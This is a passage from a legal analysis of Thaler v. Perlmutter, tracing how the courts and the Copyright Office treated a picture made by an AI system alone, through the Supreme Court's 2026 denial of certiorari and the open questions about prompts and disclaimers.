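Thaler argued in much of his brief that a copyright could pass from the machine to him, either because the machine was his employee or because he owned it. Howell replied that he first had to show that a copyright existed. If none arose when the machine made the picture, none could pass to him. She added in a footnote that the Act's definition of an employee's work refers to "his or her employment", and she took those pronouns to mean people.

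Howell also discussed several cases, including *Urantia*, about works that people attributed to spirits. In *Penguin Books v. New Christian Church of Full Endeavor* (2000), a woman had filled nearly thirty notebooks with words she believed a "Voice" was dictating to her. A federal court in New York found a valid copyright because she and two collaborators had revised and edited the notes into a book. In *Oliver v. St. Germain Foundation* (1941), a man claimed to have taken down letters from a spirit called Phylos the Thibetan. He lost his infringement suit because the defendant had used the spirit's messages but not the man's style or arrangement.

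Howell cited these cases to show that courts always look for some human contribution. They help someone like Shupe more than they helped Thaler, because they suggest that editing and arranging can support a copyright even if no human authored the words. *Penguin Books* may even help with the edits that Shupe's certificate leaves out.

Howell made clear that she was deciding little about AI itself. She expected "challenging questions" about how much human input makes the user of an AI system an author, how far that author's protection extends, and how to judge originality when nobody knows which works the system was trained on. She wrote that Thaler's case was "not nearly so complex". She would not consider his new claim that he had directed the machine, because he had told the Office the opposite.

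### What the Copyright Act assumes about authors

A panel of three judges on the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the refusal on March 18, 2025. Millett, who wrote the opinion, relied less on history than Howell and more on the text of the 1976 Act. Since the Act doesn't define "author", she looked at what its other provisions take for granted about one:

- Under section 201(a), the author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists. A machine cannot own property.
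- Under section 302(a), copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. A machine has no life to measure.
- Under section 203, an author's right to end a transfer of copyright goes after her death to her widower, children or grandchildren. A machine has no heirs.
- Under section 204(a), the owner must sign a document to transfer a copyright. A machine has no signature and no legal capacity to give one.
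- Under section 104(a), an unpublished work has protection whatever the author's "nationality or domicile". A machine has neither.
- Under section 101, a joint work is one whose authors intended to merge their contributions. In Millett's view, machines do not intend anything.

She also pointed out that the Act treats machines as tools wherever it mentions them. The section on computer programs, for example, assumes that a machine has an owner who can maintain and repair it.

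Millett acknowledged that none of these provisions is enough by itself to show that an author must be human. An author need not have children or a fixed home, and in the nineteenth century copyright law recognized married women as authors even though they often could not own property. But she argued that a machine has none of these attributes, and that replacing "author" with "machine" throughout the Act would produce provisions that make no sense, such as rules about a machine's widow.

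The provision on how long copyright lasts shows why Millett needed to argue from the Act as a whole. Works made for hire have a fixed term of 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. A fixed term could also apply to a machine's work, and Thaler later cited it as evidence that Congress had provided for nonhuman authors. Millett reasoned that the term roughly matches a possible human lifespan. This is one of her weaker arguments, because Congress could choose the same number for a company without considering lifespan. But Thaler would still have to explain the Act's other provisions.

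Millett also inferred that in 1976 Congress had adopted the Office's existing view that authors are human. Her evidence was Kaminstein's question about computers, the 1973 Compendium, and summaries of the national commission on new technology's 1975 and 1976 meetings, at which no member suggested that a computer could be an author. The commission's final report came out two years after the Act, so she used it only to show what people had thought at the time.

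This part of the opinion is less persuasive than the part on the Act's text. Kaminstein had raised a question he called difficult, and a line in an agency manual is weak evidence of what Congress intended. Thaler later objected that judges should not treat congressional silence as approval of an agency's view, especially after *Loper Bright*. The objection is reasonable, but it would not change the result, because Millett had already reached her conclusion from the Act itself.

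### Companies as authors

Thaler's best argument from the text was that companies can be authors of works made for hire. Millett replied that the Act does not quite make them authors, because under section 201(b) the employer "is considered the author". In her view, Congress chose "considered" so that rights in a person's work would pass immediately to whoever hired that person, without using "author" on its own to cover anything nonhuman.

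That last claim may go too far. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* reports that Thaler found a counterexample in the Act's definition of a "United States work", which treats legal entities with American headquarters as authors. This is a fair point against Millett's reading of "considered", but it supports authorship only by companies, not by machines.

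Thaler also claimed to be the author himself, as the machine's employer. The Review Board had rejected this claim mainly because the machine could not sign a contract. Millett reasoned more simply that the Act protects only "original works of authorship", and that "authorship" requires a human author even when an employee makes the work. This reasoning is better than the Board's because it would still apply if a future law allowed machines to make contracts.

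### What the D.C. Circuit left undecided

The Office had argued that the Constitution itself requires a human author. Millett declined to decide that question because the Act was enough to resolve the case. So the court did not rule out a new statute protecting works that machines make alone.

Millett also did not decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler the author. Howell had found that he gave up this argument before the Office. In his opening brief on appeal, he responded with only one sentence, saying that Howell had misunderstood the record. Millett called that a "bare and conclusory assertion" and treated the argument as lost.

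Millett also did not rule on works to which both a person and an AI system contributed. She mentioned the Office's refusal to register the images in *Zarya of the Dawn* and cited critics of its approach, including the Motion Picture Association. She wrote that such "line-drawing disagreements" were "neither here nor there", because Thaler had named a machine as the only author.

Artists who use AI may still want to quote Millett's description of the human author of a work made with AI as whoever "created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Read generously, it makes anyone who uses an AI system the author of what it produces. She probably didn't mean that. She was explaining that the human authorship requirement does not exclude works made with AI, and a few lines later she set aside the dispute over how much a person must contribute. The Office can respond by quoting Howell, who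 wrote that "ultimate creative control" was key to the Supreme Court's decision on photographs. Neither remark was necessary to the result, so the legal status of prompts remains unsettled by them.

Thaler asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, but none requested a vote, according to the court's order of May 12, 2025.

### The petition

Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court for certiorari on October 9, 2025. He framed the question as whether copyright can protect AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". That question was broader than the facts of his case. It could also cover someone who writes 600 prompts, whose contribution is arguably neither direct nor traditional, whereas Thaler had reported no creative contribution to the Copyright Office.

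Much of Thaler's petition repeated what he had told the Copyright Office, but it added two arguments. The first relied on *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), a case about designs on cheerleading uniforms. The Supreme Court had held that judges should consider how such a design looks, not the designer's methods or reasons. Thaler argued from this that the Office may not ask how any artwork was made.

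The second came from the old rule that whoever owns a cow also owns its calf. Thaler reasoned that whoever owns an AI system must also own what it makes, including the copyright. He cited a sixth-century Irish king who supposedly applied the rule to manuscripts: "to every cow belongs her calf, therefore to every book belongs its copy."

Thaler also argued that the Court should not wait to take up the question, because if it overturned the Office's test years later, AI development and the creative industry would already have been harmed.

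### Why the government opposed review

According to SCOTUSblog, the government gave up its right to respond. On November 26, 2025, the Court asked for a response anyway, which usually means that at least one justice wants to know more. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, replied on January 23, 2026.

*Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gave the justices three reasons to turn the case down: the D.C. Circuit was right, no other court of appeals disagreed with it, and the case was much less important than Thaler claimed. The brief also reworded his question to cover only "an image for which no human author had been identified".

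They answered the argument from *Star Athletica* by saying that the Court was interpreting the rule for "useful articles", such as clothing, and not the word "author". This is right, and a test for whether a design is separable from a uniform can't be used to determine who made a picture. Thaler had also warned that the Office's approach, if applied consistently, would end copyright in photographs. They replied that nobody in the photography cases had named the camera as the author.

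In response to the analogy of the cow and the calf, they cited section 202, which treats owning an object as separate from owning the copyright in the work it contains. The analogy fails because owning the machine might make Thaler the owner of a print that came out of it, but it wouldn't give him the copyright, just as buying a painting wouldn't.

The third reason Sauer and colleagues gave the Court was that the case "does not present any broader question" about registering works created using AI. The Office was already registering works with enough human authorship, and Thaler had disclaimed that kind of contribution. Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, called the new wording of the question "strategic" because it limited the case to its unusual facts and left open the difficult questions about collaboration between humans and AI.

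Describing the case as one that affects few people was strategic, because such a case is easier for the Court to turn down, but it was also accurate. Thaler himself had urged the Court to take the case because it involved no dispute about how much a person and an AI system had each contributed.

### Briefs from outsiders

Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues (2025) supported Thaler in *Brief of Amici Curiae*. According to IPWatchdog, they were concerned about the development of AI and about independent creators who use it and might lose out under the D.C. Circuit's rule.

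*Brief of Amici Curiae Phyllis Schlafly Eagles* (Schlafly, 2025) was written for two conservative advocacy groups. The brief's cover says it supports Thaler, but the groups agreed with him only that the Court should hear the case. According to IPWatchdog, they wanted the Court to confirm that AI-created works get no copyright. They feared that a mass of copyrighted AI output would expose human creators to infringement suits and so discourage speech. They also thought "continued silence" from the Court was no longer helpful.

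A third brief dealt more directly with the Office's everyday practice. In *Brief of Professor Lea Bishop as Amicus Curiae*, Bishop (2026) took neither side and asked whether the Office may impose special registration burdens on people who use generative software. This question is essentially about disclosure and disclaimers, which Thaler had not raised. The Court did not accept the brief for filing, and Bishop submitted a brief again six days after the case ended.

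In his *Reply Brief* (2026), Thaler urged the justices to act at once rather than wait "years for a circuit split", a disagreement between courts of appeals. The justices discussed the petition at their conference on February 27 and denied it "without comment" on March 2 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

### What a denial of certiorari means

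The Supreme Court turns down nearly all of the petitions it receives. It takes a case if at least four of the nine justices vote to hear it, so a denial shows only that fewer than four did. The justices who voted against hearing Thaler's case may have thought that the D.C. Circuit was right, that the facts were too unusual, or that other courts should consider the question first. In *United States v. Carver* (1923), the Court explained that a denial "imports no expression of opinion upon the merits of the case".

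The denial ended Thaler's American case, although the Artificial Inventor Project says he has an application pending in India. The denial set no national precedent, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) points out that the Court can still consider the human authorship requirement in a later case.

The D.C. Circuit's decision still stands. It binds the federal trial court in Washington and later panels of the D.C. Circuit, and judges elsewhere can follow it if they find it convincing. The decision covers a fairly important court, because the Office is in Washington and applicants can challenge its refusals there. But Allen sued in Colorado and Sahni's company sued in California, so an applicant may be able to avoid the decision by suing closer to home.

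An applicant who named a machine as the only author would very probably lose in other circuits too. The Seventh Circuit said in the wildflower garden case that an author must be human, the Ninth Circuit has strongly implied it, and Thaler could not cite a court of appeals that had ruled otherwise. The courts' agreement predated the Supreme Court's denial on March 2, 2026, which only ended Thaler's appeals.

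### The practice, item by item

The table compares the main parts of the Office's practice with what Thaler's case actually decided.

| The Office's rule | Did Thaler's case test it? | Where it stands now |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system cannot be an author | Yes, and both courts agreed with the Office | Binding in the D.C. Circuit and persuasive elsewhere |
| An AI system cannot create a work made for hire | Yes, and both courts agreed with the Office | Binding in the D.C. Circuit and persuasive elsewhere |
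| The user of an AI system is the author only of expression she controlled | No, because Thaler claimed to be the author too late | Undecided in the D.C. Circuit; the Office judges each work on its facts |
| Prompts alone do not make the user an author | No, because Thaler told the Office of no prompts | The Office's view under current technology; Allen disputes it in Colorado |
| Applicants must disclaim AI-generated material that is more than de minimis | No, because Thaler had no human part to separate from the rest | The Office still requires it; Allen's judge may rule on it |
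| An author can claim her own work if it is still perceptible in the output | No, because Thaler told the Office of no drawing or photograph of his own | The Office's rule since 2025; Sahni's company is challenging an earlier refusal in California |
| A person can claim her selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material | No, because Thaler claimed none | The Office registers such claims, and older cases about other material support it |

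So the case tested two of the seven rules. The more than 7,000 registrations with AI disclaimers depend on the other five.

The two groups of rules are connected, however. Under *Feist*, copyright covers only the parts of a work that are original to its author. If the D.C. Circuit is right in *Thaler* that an author must be human, then any part of a picture that no human authored has no copyright, whatever its size. The Office needs this human-authorship rule to justify asking for a disclaimer.

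The Office also needs to show that no human authored the part in question. Thaler conceded this about his picture, but Allen denies it about his, and nothing in *Thaler* helps a judge decide whether Allen or the Office is right.

### Did the denial settle AI copyright?

The Supreme Court does not express agreement with anyone when it denies review. Some commentators described the denial in Thaler as close to a final answer, and Bomboy was mistaken when he ended his article by writing that the Court had "agreed" with the Solicitor General and the D.C. Circuit.

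Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word*, called the denial "the end of the road – at least for now" and noted that it does not necessarily prevent further litigation. He compared it with Thaler's patent case, in which a federal appeals court held in 2022 that an inventor must be a natural person and the Supreme Court also declined to review the decision. He read both cases as meaning that anyone who wants protection needs "a human in the process".

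This is sound as a prediction about machines named as authors or inventors, but it could mislead artists, because a human, Allen, took part in the process and still got no registration. Morgan Lewis came closer to the Office's position by saying that businesses need "sufficient human involvement in the direction, prompting, or alteration" of a work. Even that wording could lead readers to overestimate prompting, which the Office does not accept as sufficient on its own.

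The law firm Sterne Kessler read the case more narrowly. In its view, human authorship is still a firm requirement, but the line between AI-assisted and AI-generated works "remains contested", and Allen's case may clarify it next.

The narrow reading of *Thaler*, that it left open how much a person must contribute, is clearly the better one. Howell listed the harder questions and said that Thaler's case did not involve them. Millett said that disputes about how much AI had contributed were irrelevant to her decision. Sauer and his colleagues, writing for the government, then told the Supreme Court that the case did not raise the question of how much a person must contribute. The government won at every stage and had no reason to understate its victory once the case was over, but the opinions do not support a broader one. It would also be awkward for the government to tell the judge in Colorado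 that *Thaler* had already decided whether prompting can amount to authorship.

The denial still has some practical value for the Office, because a Supreme Court opinion on authorship might also have undermined the Office's approach to prompts. For now, the Office's lawyers can cite a unanimous appellate decision for the basic rule and argue only about how to apply it.

### Who could change the practice

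Congress could change any of the seven rules by amending the Copyright Act. Millett referred Thaler's policy arguments to Congress and wrote that there would be "time enough" to deal with machines that respond to incentives, such as the android Data from *Star Trek*. But the Copyright Office told Congress in its 2025 report that nobody had made the case for new protection. If Congress did protect works that machines make alone, someone would presumably sue over the constitutional question that Millett avoided. Congress might get around that question by relying on its power over interstate commerce, as it does for trademarks, instead of its power over copyright.

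Courts are more likely to act first, because Allen and Sahni's company have already sued. If the Tenth Circuit ruled that prompts like Allen's can make someone an author, that would not contradict the D.C. Circuit, which left the question open. The Supreme Court most often takes a case when courts of appeals disagree, and they would disagree on prompting only after a second court of appeals ruled the other way. That could easily take years. Thaler was right about the delay, but a ruling on his picture would probably not have answered the question most artists are waiting on.

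The Office can also change much of the practice itself. It said in the 2025 report that it would keep monitoring the technology, and it could issue new guidance on prompts or raise the threshold for disclaimers without Congress. It now has less freedom to change the basic rule. Thaler had always described the human authorship requirement as a policy that the Office invented and could drop, but the D.C. Circuit held in March 2025 that the Copyright Act itself imposes it. A Register who began registering machine-made pictures would contradict a binding interpretation of the statute.

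### The fight over the Register's removal

The Trump administration fired Perlmutter as Register in May 2025, and she sued to keep her job. The D.C. Circuit allowed her to continue leading the Office while her case proceeds.

On October 30, 2025, in *Request to Hold Petition for Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Thaler's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to put off his petition until it had dealt with the government's request to remove Perlmutter and with *Trump v. Slaughter*, another case about the president's power to fire officials. Sauer and colleagues answered that the outcome of those cases could not affect the Review Board's final decision on Thaler's picture, which it made in February 2022, years before either dispute arose. That is hard to dispute, since nobody questioned Perlmutter's authority at the time.

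In June 2026, the Supreme Court refused for now to let the administration remove Perlmutter, according to Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now*. That left the D.C. Circuit's order in place but did not decide whether the firing was lawful. By the autumn, the administration was again asking the D.C. Circuit to let it remove her. Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reports the administration's argument that a Supreme Court decision protecting Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook for now doesn't entitle Perlmutter to the same treatment.

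If the administration succeeds in removing Perlmutter, a new Register could rewrite the guidance on prompts and disclaimers, and would also sit on the Review Board. But the administration has shown little sign of wanting to abandon the human authorship requirement. While it was trying to remove Perlmutter, its Solicitor General defended in the Supreme Court her Office's refusal to register Thaler's picture.
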